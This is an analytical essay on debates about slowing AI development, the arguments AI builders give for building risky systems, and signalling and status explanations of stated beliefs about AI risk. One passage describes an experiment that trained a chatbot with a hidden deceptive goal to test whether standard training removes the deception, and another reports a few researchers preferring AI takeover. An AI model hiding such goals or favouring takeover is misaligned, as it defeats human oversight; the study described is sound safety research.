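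Grace had conceded much of this in advance. She wrote that some versions of the idea got serious attention under other names, that she saw only her own corner of a large community, and that her diagnosis might be unfair. She thought the community lacked work on slowing AI now and a willingness to call it that. Her disagreement with Brundage is therefore smaller than it first looks. People who say "coordination" instead of "slow down" may be avoiding conflict, as she suspects, but they may also have found that AI companies are more willing to discuss coordination.

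### What has changed since 2022

Restraining AI development is no longer a taboo subject. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and groups such as Pause AI have campaigned for a halt since then. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort on restraint but warns that the drawbacks of particular measures could outweigh their benefits. It also rejects the view, which hardly anyone needed to answer in 2022, that the AI safety community should more or less give up technical work and campaign instead.

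Leaders of AI companies have also shifted towards supporting a slowdown. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

One explanation is that the reasons people gave in 2022 were rationalisations, which they dropped once supporting a slowdown became respectable. Another is that the reasons were sincere and circumstances changed. The evidence differs from one reason to another.

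The claim that AI researchers were practically impossible to convince looks worst, because it was already doubtful when people made it. In December 2022, Grace could cite a survey in which the median researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. She also found that strangers, including a make-up artist and several taxi drivers, were quite ready to worry about AI. These encounters are anecdotal, but anyone could have looked up the survey. People who didn't may have preferred not to know, or they may have generalised from the sceptics they argued with online, whom Grace thought unusually hard to persuade.

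The argument for waiting to slow AI development looks better. Alexander noted in 2022 that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had talked about pausing once superintelligence was close. If AI leaders support a slowdown now that systems are much more capable, their behaviour is consistent with that argument. Hassabis raised the idea of a later pause in advance, so he can't have invented it afterwards to excuse the delay.

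People still fear losing to China, but some now think that modest rules wouldn't end the United States' lead. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises a later essay in which Alexander argues that America has about ten times as much computing power as China and that safety regulations would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a system. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2022, because a rule that adds 2% to costs is very different from a pause. But it suggests that people had also used an objection to stopping AI against much milder measures.

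A company that publicly supports a slowdown also gives up little until it slows down. According to the Associated Press, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could hold talks about safety. The lawsuit shows that the legal risk was real, though a sceptic might see the request as another excuse for delay. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. How each company acts without one is better evidence of how much it wants to slow down than its public support.

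## Arguments for building a technology one fears

Some people who build AI think it could kill everyone. Elon Musk once warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and later started an AI company. In June 2025 he explained that he had delayed because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real, but had realised that it was happening whether he took part or not. Given the choice between being a spectator and a participant, he said, "I'd rather be a participant." He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes these remarks.

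Musk relied on the claim that AI will happen anyway. Other builders argue that a careful company is better than a careless one, or that a worried person can do more good inside a company than outside it. These arguments rest on different premises, though people often treat them as one.

### It will happen anyway

In its strongest form, the argument is:

- Other people will build equally dangerous AI, about as soon, whatever this builder does.
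- Refusing to build it would therefore make nobody safer.
- Taking part would bring some benefit to the builder or to the world.
- So the builder may as well take part.

People who argue that somebody will build AI anyway can easily overlook timing. Refusing to build it might still make people safer if it delayed AI by a few years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow the Americans' work. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow Chinese laboratories too, because they would have less to copy.

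A single company has a better case than a whole country for claiming that holding back would change nothing. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had temporarily slowed the growth of its models, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta, which was speeding up. A single engineer may have a stronger case still if the company can hire somebody else, but some researchers are hard to replace. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, says laboratories offer some researchers $100 million packages because so few people can do the work. Those researchers can't easily claim that leaving would change nothing.

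Each of a thousand researchers could also be right that quitting alone would make little difference, although AI development would slow down a great deal if they all quit. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement said every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

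People who build AI only because others would build it anyway should welcome such an agreement, because it would remove their reason. The book supplement complained in 2025 that AI researchers who cited China as their reason for building AI hadn't even raised the idea of a treaty. That complaint no longer applies to the signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing required little of them, though, and one signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

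Even if the premises are true, the argument shows only that taking part does no extra harm. Many people think a lookout shares the blame for a burglary, even if the burglars would have succeeded without one.

### A careful builder is better than a careless one

Anthropic makes the more ambitious claim that its taking part reduces the danger. kouteiheika, a commenter on a technology forum, quotes a passage in which the company says it may be building one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet presses forward. It denies that this is cognitive dissonance and calls it "a calculated bet". The bet depends on four premises:

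- Powerful AI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does.
- Companies at the frontier, meaning those with the most advanced models, can do a lot to make it safer.
- Anthropic would take more care than the developers who would otherwise be at the frontier.
- Its care would remove more danger than its competition adds.

If all four are true, the world is safer with Anthropic in the race.

Amodei restated the case in a September 2026 essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports his argument that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He wrote that Anthropic had "sought a middle way", but that he had become convinced the risks required more prudence. This version no longer depends on AI being inevitable. If others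 would build it, authoritarian powers might get it first. If nobody else would, humanity would lose the benefits, though this is a reason to build it only if the benefits are worth the risk.

The fourth premise is the hardest to check. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds powerful AI first and 10% if a careful company does. If a careful company joins the race with a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20%, or about 16.7%. But if the extra competitor makes every company hurry, and this adds four percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall chance is about 20.7%, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

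Joining the race reduces the overall risk only if *q* × (*r* − *c*) is greater than *a*, where *q* is the careful company's chance of being first, *r* is the risk if a careless company wins, *c* is the risk if a careful one wins, and *a* is the risk added by the extra competition. Nobody knows these numbers. The formula also omits the possibility that rivals may adopt Anthropic's safety research and become less dangerous, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

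Jacob Coxon's experience suggests that *r* − *c* may be small. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, and then resigned, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. But he is only one researcher, and one company could be much better than the other even if both fall short. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. If he is right, differences in care between companies could matter less than the problems none of them knows how to solve.

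### Doing more from inside

Someone worried about AI can reason in a similar way about taking a job at an AI company. She believes the company will build AI whether or not she works there. As an employee, she could study its newest models and influence its decisions. She expects the good this does to outweigh the harm of helping the company's business, so she concludes that she should take the job.

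This argument is most convincing for research that outsiders can't do. In 2023 Evan Hubinger was creating a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, he wanted to know whether the usual training methods would remove the deception. Such an experiment needs a capable model that the researcher can retrain. Anthropic justifies its own existence in a similar way, holding that leading on safety requires building the most advanced models. But The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* points out that more powerful AI is also more likely to behave in dangerous ways.

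The argument is weaker for an engineer whose job is to make models more capable, because her daily work adds to the danger and her influence on safety may be slight. It can also fail for people who work on policy or write about AI. Sun says the public would correctly see them as doing a laboratory's marketing and lobbying.

The individual also has to predict that she will still be willing to object after several years of salary and friendships at the company. Some people do object, and they can have influence by leaving. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* cites Coxon's resignation as one reason anxiety about AI risk entered the mainstream. He could report what his colleagues feared because he had worked with them.

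### Buterin's test

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts arguments like these because people can so easily use them to justify whatever they already wanted. In his November 2025 essay *Galaxy brain resistance*, named after internet slang for reasoning that is too clever for its own good, he defines a style of argument's galaxy brain resistance as how hard it is to use in this way. He writes that arguments that can justify anything imply nothing, and compares galaxy brain resistance with the idea that a scientific theory must be open to disproof.

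He thinks arguments from inevitability do badly on this test. A seller of weapons or spam software can also say that customers would find another supplier. Stating the claim can also help make it true, because if every company announces that its rivals will build dangerous AI, each has more reason to build it first.

Buterin has the same complaint about arguments for gaining power to do good. A person who wants power for good ends and a person who simply wants power may behave identically until they have it. The careful-builder argument has this weakness because a company can't stay at the frontier without a lot of money, computing power and freedom from interference. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus uses the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times for its aim of benefiting humanity, and that public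 shareholders will have no say in how the founders run the company. This control could protect the purpose from investors who care only about profit, but it would protect the founders equally well if they abandoned the purpose.

His third example is the claim that one is doing more from within. An employee can use it to justify staying through almost any scandal, since the worse the company behaves, the more it seems to need a good person inside.

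Buterin recommends two remedies. One is to adopt firm rules that a clever argument can't override. Someone who has decided never to lie for an employer doesn't have to work out, under pressure, whether a particular lie would save lives. The other is to avoid incentives that distort one's reasoning, such as owning shares in a company whose conduct one has to judge. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that speeds up progress on the most advanced fully autonomous AI.

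### Whether an argument open to abuse can be sound

Buterin's test considers how people can use an argument, but dishonest people can use sound arguments too. A smoke-alarm salesman may be right that a house's wiring is dangerous, and some things do happen whether or not a particular person takes part.

The test is more useful for deciding how much to learn from someone offering an argument. Suppose 90% of companies that were more careful than their rivals would say so, and so would 80% of those that weren't. Someone who thought a company had a 50% chance of being more careful than its rivals should raise that only to about 53% after hearing the claim. To learn more, they would have to look at how the company behaves.

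Arguments against building AI can also have low galaxy brain resistance. One can imagine almost any new technology leading to catastrophe, so a person who disliked AI for other reasons could always say that even a tiny chance of extinction is too much. Like the argument from inevitability, this argument needs evidence of how likely the outcome is.

Buterin faces the problem himself, because he supports prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and the cryptocurrency industry profits from them. In his defence, he points out that people were arguing for prediction markets long before anyone made much money from them. This is a fair defence, because the profits can't have inspired an argument that came before them, though they might explain why so many people have since taken it up.

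By this standard, the claim that China will otherwise win is a poor explanation of why OpenAI exists, because its founders didn't give this reason at the start, according to the book supplement. The careful-builder argument is a better explanation for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021 out of concern about safety. But an argument adopted later can still be sincere. Chinese laboratories are much closer rivals now than they were in 2015, so an honest person could have begun to worry about them since then.

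The remedies have limits too. A rule against working for any frontier company would have prohibited Hubinger's experiment, and a person can pick a firm rule because it suits her. Avoiding money from AI companies doesn't remove every incentive, since someone who earns a living by warning about AI also has an income and friends to lose by changing her mind.

### How builders might get used to the danger

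*Making Sense of the Death Race* tries to explain why people would build something they think could kill them. It accepts that money and the argument from inevitability are part of the reason, but holds that such explanations are too neat to account for most people, and gives more weight to ordinary human failings.

One explanation is that people become used to risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster at 10–25%. Even the lower figure is 10,000 times as high as the engineers' limit, yet he can discuss it calmly in an interview. A footnote gives a better-documented example from medicine. Deaths from anaesthesia stayed between 1 and 10 per 10,000 operations for more than two decades, then fell about a hundredfold after anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring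 standards in the 1980s. Anaesthetists had probably grown used to the earlier rate because it compared well with other medical risks.

The comparison with bridges assumes that the alternative to a dangerous bridge is no bridge. Amodei thinks that if Anthropic stopped, somebody else would build the technology, perhaps with less care. His calm could therefore come from this argument as well as from habit. But if the argument is mistaken, habit would help explain why he hasn't noticed.

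Builders may also become too attached to a solution. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel prizes and still promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for everything from cancer to heart disease. The supplement compares AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores engineers' letters about specific problems, and puts the chance of any trouble at 20%. It argues that such a figure sounds like something people say when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone. That is a reason not to rely on the figure, but it doesn't show how inaccurate the figure is. The examples also include only brilliant people who were wrong. Examples of engineers whose colleagues wrongly called their plans hopeless would support the opposite conclusion.

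The supplement also suggests that some builders say AI could end the world without feeling it. Its example is a person who, before starting a leading AI company, predicted that AI would probably destroy the world but that people would build some excellent businesses first. The supplement argues that this remark shows no grief or horror, and that the speaker was probably not imagining the deaths of his friends. He may not have been, but what a person does about a danger is better evidence of belief than the mood in which he describes it. Surgeons talk calmly about operations that might kill the patient, and people can plan sensibly for their own deaths without feeling much at the time.

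The last explanation is that the people who start AI companies are those who have managed to convince themselves that things will be all right. In 2015 some people already thought it would be very hard to make superintelligent AI safe, and according to the supplement none of them founded OpenAI.

Founders of AI companies could underestimate the danger even if everyone reasoned honestly. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 30%, and a hundred capable people make unbiased estimates that scatter around it. If only those with estimates below 10% are willing to start a company, every founder will underestimate the danger. Likewise, if only those with estimates above 50% become campaigners, every campaigner will overestimate it. This selection is a reason to discount founders' optimism and campaigners' pessimism without accusing either group of making excuses.

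The supplement marks much of this as guesswork, with phrases such as "we suspect" and "or so we guess", though its authors had spoken to many of the people who now run AI companies. It also says that it doesn't matter how executives excuse their actions, because people have often done reckless things for money and acclaim. That is reasonable if the question is whether such behaviour is surprising, but the excuses matter more to somebody who wants to change the behaviour. An executive who builds only because rivals do would probably stop if a treaty stopped everyone, whereas one who is sure his own solution will work might fight the treaty.

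### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

Sun talked with researchers in the laboratories, some of them friends and some strangers, for about an hour each, and promised not to quote them by name. She described what she heard in an interview recorded on 4 June 2026, which 80,000 Hours summarises in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*.

Many researchers expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years, and Sun says that estimates of a 10% chance that AI would kill everybody were not uncommon. When she asked why they continued, the more common answer was that they hoped AI would cure all diseases, make goods very cheap and free people from work they dislike. Their argument doesn't depend on AI being inevitable, since they think the possible gains justify the risk. But the risk falls on everyone, and Sun notes that much of the public doesn't share their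 idea of a good future, since many Americans, for example, want to have a job.

Sun also encountered a widespread belief that the path of technology is already fixed. A researcher at Anthropic might worry about the company's work but expect OpenAI, Google and xAI to continue even if Anthropic stopped. He would then reason that he could help make a safer product and might as well secure a share of the money. This reasoning combines all three of the builders' arguments with a financial motive unrelated to safety.

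The financial motive comes partly from what these people believe about AI. Some young workers fear that once AI can do most jobs, anyone who doesn't own part of an AI company will belong to a "permanent underclass". Sun says the phrase is partly a joke but influences where people work. A friend told her that about half of her group of doctoral students at Berkeley were leaving early to join laboratories. A person with this fear wants shares because she expects AI to be powerful, so her interest in money is not evidence that she is insincere about the technology.

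A smaller number of people told Sun that they didn't mind whether humans stayed in control, or even preferred that AI take over. She doesn't think this view is common in the laboratories.

Sun doesn't say how many people gave each answer, and nobody else can check anonymous conversations. Researchers may have been franker with her than they would be in public. But people don't always know their own motives, and a researcher drawn mainly by the salary might sincerely believe he came to cure diseases.

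### Telling a sincere bet from an excuse

Statements of concern can't settle whether a company is sincere, partly because companies can benefit from making them. Sun thinks an executive who cared little about safety might pretend to care to recruit the many good researchers who do. A commitment is better evidence if the company makes it in advance, outsiders can check it, and keeping it later requires a sacrifice that a company looking for an excuse would refuse to make.

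In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay, calls this a pledge that the company would never have to keep. But a sincere company might also make such a pledge if it believed that slowing down alone would hand the lead to careless rivals. Conditional pledges like this one are therefore little help in judging whether a company is sincere.

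TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained in September 2026 that none of the companies calling for a slowdown had named a future model that it would delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model later that month after the model did badly in safety evaluations. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than a hundred others were following.

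*Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that this delay shows much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can see when training starts, and the products that earn money now came out as usual. The essay accepts that there probably was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain part of the rise, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a great loss.

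Anthropic seems to have given up more in its handling of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Amodei says that the company held the model back from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. The concern was cyberattacks, so the decision is evidence that Anthropic will give up a competitive advantage over a danger it can already demonstrate. It is harder to know whether it would give up as much over a danger that is still speculative.

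Amodei also wants laws that would bind his own company, Anthropic, and compares them to the rules requiring aircraft to pass technical tests. But supporting a law before it passes demands little of a company, and strict rules could hurt small competitors more than Anthropic. His support would be stronger evidence of his sincerity if he kept backing a bill after it turned out to cost Anthropic more than its rivals.

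Companies can also rewrite a promise before it constrains them. Critics accused Anthropic of weakening its commitments in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it requires of itself as its models improve. A company may have good reason to revise a policy as it learns more about the danger. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently on their own, and that he changed his mind when they became more capable. His explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if he had said in 2023 which capabilities would change his mind.

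Someone who hopes to do more from inside an AI company can write down, before she joins, what would make her resign and give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI. If one of those things happens and she stays, she will at least have to explain to her friend what has changed.

Anthropic will soon have to make a decision of this kind. It has said that it will extend its delay if its work on security isn't good enough by January, and it has promised outside evaluators permanent access to its systems. Anthropic alone decides what counts as good enough. If it published the standard beforehand and let the evaluators report whether the work met it, outsiders could see whether Anthropic extended the delay if the work fell short.

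## When a stated belief is a signal of status

A company that promises to slow down is asking outsiders to believe something about it that they can't observe, as is a job applicant who promises to work hard. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an employer can learn about applicants from what they did before being hired.

In Spence's main example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and more able workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs less able workers 1, counting effort as well as money, and costs more able workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs more able workers 0.75 and would cost less able workers 1.5, so only the more able get it. The employer then finds that his educated workers are better, although in this example education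 didn't improve anyone's work.

The same reasoning applies to a group that wants to know which of its members believe in its cause. Suppose the group's approval is worth 4 to anyone, and people can earn it by making a sacrifice, such as leaving a well-paid job. The sacrifice is a loss of 6 to an insincere person but only 2 to a sincere believer, because she gets some satisfaction from acting on her beliefs.

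| The sacrifice | Sincere believer's gain | Insincere person's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the sincere 2 and the insincere 6 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Costs everyone 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

When the losses from the sacrifice differ in this way, only the sincere make it, so the group can tell who they are. The group learns nothing about who is sincere if everyone would lose 1, because everyone then makes the sacrifice.

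Too much approval can also make the signal unreliable. If approval became worth 7, an insincere person who gave up 6 to get it would still gain 1. So people who take up an unpopular cause usually believe in it, but a fashionable cause also attracts people who don't.

Most real signals are less clear-cut than either row of the table. *The application of Signalling Theory to health-related trust problems*, a paper on herbal clinics in Ghana and Tanzania, uses the term "semi-sorting" for signals that are harder for dishonest people to send but that some of them can still fake. If a group has equal numbers of sincere and insincere people, and all of the sincere but only one in ten of the insincere make a sacrifice, about 91% of those who make it are sincere.

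A signal that works conveys true information, so a stated belief can be both a signal and sincere, even though people often say "that's just signalling" to mean that someone is insincere. In the example where the signal is harder for insincere people to send, only sincere people send it. A critic who wants to show insincerity has to show that people who don't mean it can easily send the signal too.

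Signalling also doesn't have to be deliberate. Spence remarks that a student "need not think of himself as signaling", since he may just want the better-paid job. Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling* gives the biologists' example of a peacock, which signals its strength without intending to, because only a strong bird could survive with such a heavy and conspicuous tail.

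A researcher who gives up her career to warn people about AI shows that she believes the warning, but people also make sacrifices for mistaken causes, so her sacrifice doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

### From sacrifices to opinions

Making a statement is much easier than leaving a job, but Wernerfelt (2024), in *The origin and function of arbitrary signals*, explains how a statement could still be a credible signal. People who think a controversial claim is false will think less of anyone who makes it. That may matter little to someone who wants to join a group that likes the claim, but it will matter a lot to someone who wants to get on with everybody. Wernerfelt's main application is the denial of election results. In his model, it doesn't matter whether the speaker believes the claim, but some people have to think it false, because a statement that everybody accepts can't distinguish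 one group from another.

If this is right, saying that AI could cause extinction revealed more about a speaker's loyalties when most people found the idea absurd than after the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about it. This would be true even if the danger from AI had not changed.

Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson make a much broader claim in their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain*. As Hanson summarises it in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), people say they go to school to learn and to the doctor to get well, but their real motives are often more selfish and include a lot of showing off. He thinks people talk less to exchange useful information than to display their mental tools. On this view, a dinner guest who brings up human extinction may mainly be showing that she can handle a big subject.

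Tyler Cowen, interviewing Hanson, asked him roughly how much human behaviour is signalling. Hanson said "well over 90 percent" in a rich society. Cowen then asked about introverts, who seem to avoid having an audience. Hanson suggested that they may be showing people that they have little to hide, so that others can trust them. That may be true of some introverts, but a theory that can explain both talkative and quiet people is of little use in predicting how either will behave.

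Hanson thinks people urge relatives to get medical treatment partly to show that they care. Neither the relatives nor the onlookers know which treatments work, so the people urging treatment don't pay much attention to that either. If the audience knew more, they would have to find treatments that worked to impress it. Wanting to look good can therefore improve people's beliefs when the audience is well informed. A researcher who hopes to impress colleagues who understand AI has a reason to check her arguments, whether she thinks the danger is large or small.

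The philosopher Eric Funkhouser considers beliefs themselves as well as statements in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* (2021). He starts from the fact that people are good at working out what others believe and treat them accordingly. If a belief reliably wins its holder friends or jobs, it may persist for that reason. A belief is a signal only if other people can learn something they care about from it besides its content. For instance, Americans can infer from someone's denial of climate change that the person is a Republican. A belief about the quickest way home from work is a poor candidate for a signal because hardly anyone discusses it.

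Funkhouser argues that these are real beliefs, which affect how people vote and what they think is right. He also expects people to need some link between their beliefs and the evidence, and so to rationalise when a belief departs from it. This fits Kunda's finding that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. But Funkhouser relied on analysis rather than experiments, so he shows how beliefs could become signals but doesn't measure how often they do.

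*Showing our seams*, a reply to an earlier paper by Funkhouser, finds his case persuasive but too narrow, because people may also signal to themselves and may signal with attitudes that fall short of full belief. In *The Signaling Mind*, a description of his book project, Funkhouser has since extended his account to include signals to oneself. The point about partial belief could matter in debates about AI risk, because someone who tells friends that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years, yet pays into a pension as before, may be neither lying nor fully convinced.

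### When being wrong costs the believer little

In Cardiff University's *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), an essay for general readers, Funkhouser compares the mind to the bakeries where his father worked. Production staff made good bread, sales staff persuaded people to buy it, and the managers always came from sales. Likewise, people need accurate beliefs to get by, but they also need beliefs that others will like. He thinks they are usually unaware that this need for approval influences what they believe. Better information may not correct such beliefs, because people have an incentive to explain it away, so he recommends changing what other people reward.

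Dan Williams, also a philosopher, calls beliefs of this kind socially adaptive. In *Fashionable Ideas*, he contrasts how people judge ideas with an ideal world in which they would consider only things like an idea's evidence and predictions. He theorises that people form beliefs partly according to the rewards and punishments they expect from others, generally without noticing. This can happen even if the belief reveals nothing about them. For example, a job applicant who overrates himself may get the job because his confidence misleads the interviewers.

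Social rewards should influence people's beliefs more when being wrong does them less harm. A man who rejects a vaccine to fit in with his friends may fall ill, which gives him some reason to get the facts right. An ordinary person's opinion about AI risk has almost no effect on what happens to her, and if AI does kill everyone, it will kill those who predicted it too. She therefore has little reason to put accuracy ahead of her friends' approval, whether she worries about AI or laughs at the worry. An official or the head of a laboratory has more reason to be accurate, because his decisions could affect his own survival.

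### Moral grandstanding

Since AI risk concerns the deaths of billions of people, talking about it can make someone look morally good. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke use the term "moral grandstanding" for moral talk meant to impress others with the speaker's own moral qualities. For example, a speaker might try to impress a conference by saying that she has lost more sleep over humanity's future than anyone else in the room. Their definition depends on the speaker's motive, so a grandstander can believe every word she says and can also be right.

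*Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (2019) reports six studies of this motive, with students, online workers and nationally representative samples of Americans. The researchers developed a ten-item questionnaire to measure how strongly people are motivated to grandstand. The answers fitted two ways of seeking status that psychologists already recognised, prestige (wanting others to admire you) and dominance (wanting others to give way).

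The studies are good evidence that some people want status from moral talk more than others do, and will say so when asked. But a questionnaire can miss people who hide the motive from themselves, the group Simler and Hanson have most in mind. It also measures a general tendency, so a high score doesn't show that a person was grandstanding when she gave a particular warning about AI, let alone that the warning was wrong.

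### Three accusations in one

Suppose a researcher tells her friends that AI could kill everyone, and they admire her for saying so. An observer calls this "status-signalling". He could mean any of the three claims in the table, and they lead to different expectations about her.

| What the observer may mean | What she thinks in private | What happens if her friends stop admiring the view |
|---|---|---|
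| She is lying | The danger is small | She stops saying it, and her private opinion stays the same |
| She sincerely believes it because the belief brings her admiration | The danger is serious | She gradually comes to doubt it |
| She believes it on the evidence and also enjoys the admiration | The danger is serious | She goes on believing it, though she may say it less often |

The same table would do for a researcher who tells a room full of investors that AI is perfectly safe, with the opinions reversed.

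People can easily find evidence for the mildest claim and then talk as if it proved the harshest. Almost everyone enjoys being admired for their opinions, so evidence that the researcher does too gives no reason to think that she is lying or that she would change her mind if the admiration stopped.

What people say in private helps to identify lies. AI researchers also expressed worry in Jasmine Sun's anonymous interviews, which counts against the idea that they only pretend to worry in public. The interviews don't show whether they worry because of the evidence or because their colleagues do.

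A person's history can help show whether status explains her belief. If a researcher was already worried about AI risk before she met the friends who admire her for it, their admiration can't have produced the belief, although it may help to keep it going. It also helps to know whether she changes her estimate when she hears a good objection. But the causes can be mixed. The evidence may have persuaded her that the risk was 5%, and her friends' approval may have made it comfortable to say 20%.

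### What a status explanation has to predict

Status comes from a particular audience, so anyone who explains a belief by status should be able to say whose respect the believer wants and which belief that audience rewards. The explanation also implies that the belief will change if the rewards change.

If a young programmer thinks AI risk is nonsense because he wants to impress company founders who think the same, he should be more dismissive than programmers who know as much as he does but don't care about founders. If he moves to a laboratory where colleagues take the danger seriously, he should slowly become less dismissive. If he keeps his opinion for years while it harms his reputation there, the status explanation was probably wrong. Its defender could reply that the programmer must still be trying to impress his old friends. That is possible, but a defender who can choose a new audience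 after every failed prediction can keep the explanation whatever the programmer does.

A successful prediction can also mislead, because rewards and evidence often change together. When leading researchers signed the 2023 statement, they made worrying about extinction more respectable, but they also gave outsiders a reason to think it more likely. If worry then increased, either status or an ordinary response to expert opinion could explain it. The programmer who joins a laboratory likewise meets new arguments along with new colleagues, and he may have applied because he already had doubts.

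To separate the influence of an audience from that of information, researchers could give all participants the same material on AI risk, then tell each one, at random, that company founders, safety researchers or nobody would see their answers. Differences between the groups would show that people adjust what they say to their audience. Showing that their beliefs change too would take longer, because friendships and reputations influence beliefs over years.

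### Opinions that mark someone as clever

Scott Alexander described another way opinions might bring status in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010), an essay for LessWrong, a discussion site where many people in the AI safety community first met these ideas. He begins with people who have recently become rich, who buy flashy cars and jewellery so that nobody will think they are poor. Families who have been rich for generations run no such risk. They avoid flashy things so that nobody will mistake them for the newly rich, which makes them look a little more like the poor. Economists call this countersignalling.

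Alexander thinks people do something similar with opinions. A five-year-old knows that death is bad. It takes more thought to notice that death also has benefits, such as making room for the young, so pointing them out can make a person look clever. Some people then exaggerate and say that death is good. Someone cleverer still, who wants to stand apart from them, can go back to saying that death is bad. Alexander calls this last person a meta-contrarian.

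Alexander expects this pattern where one side has obvious points in its favour, the other has subtle ones, and the truth is hard to establish. Nobody tries to look clever by saying that one plus one is three. Spence's model suggests why the process might not stop. Alexander notes that once one person has thought of a subtle opinion, anyone can copy it. An opinion that is this easy to copy soon stops distinguishing clever people from others, so people who want to stand out need another one.

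Opinions about AI could easily go through these stages. A child who has seen a film about killer robots thinks that AI might kill everyone. A better-informed adult explains that this is science fiction, and that the real problems are ones such as faked videos and lost jobs. A third person can outdo him by arguing that extinction is a serious possibility, for reasons that have nothing to do with robots in films. Once enough clever people have said so, a fourth can find their fear naive. Worrying and not worrying can both look sophisticated, depending on the audience, so people can dismiss either view by saying "she only says it to seem clever".

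Alexander warns that the order of the opinions doesn't show which is true. He agrees with the child and the meta-contrarian about death. But on global warming he sides with the people in the middle, who worry about it, against the cleverer-sounding sceptics who came after them. A person can also return to a simple opinion because they have examined the objections and found them weak.

Alexander's evidence is mostly his own impressions, for example that there are more climate sceptics among the libertarian programmers he knows than among college professors. This example is weak support for his theory, because libertarians have other reasons to doubt a problem whose usual remedy is regulation. But his practical advice doesn't depend on it. He tells readers not to drop an opinion merely because it is meta-contrarian, since that would only add another stage of contrarianism, but to be especially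 careful with opinions they greatly enjoy arguing for.

### "Doomer" as an insult

Sun's reporting suggests that different audiences reward different opinions about AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, summarises her as saying that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. In the interview itself, Sun said she mainly meant start-ups and venture capital, which still make up most of the technology industry. She thinks this is less true of the leading AI laboratories, where many people could be called doomers.

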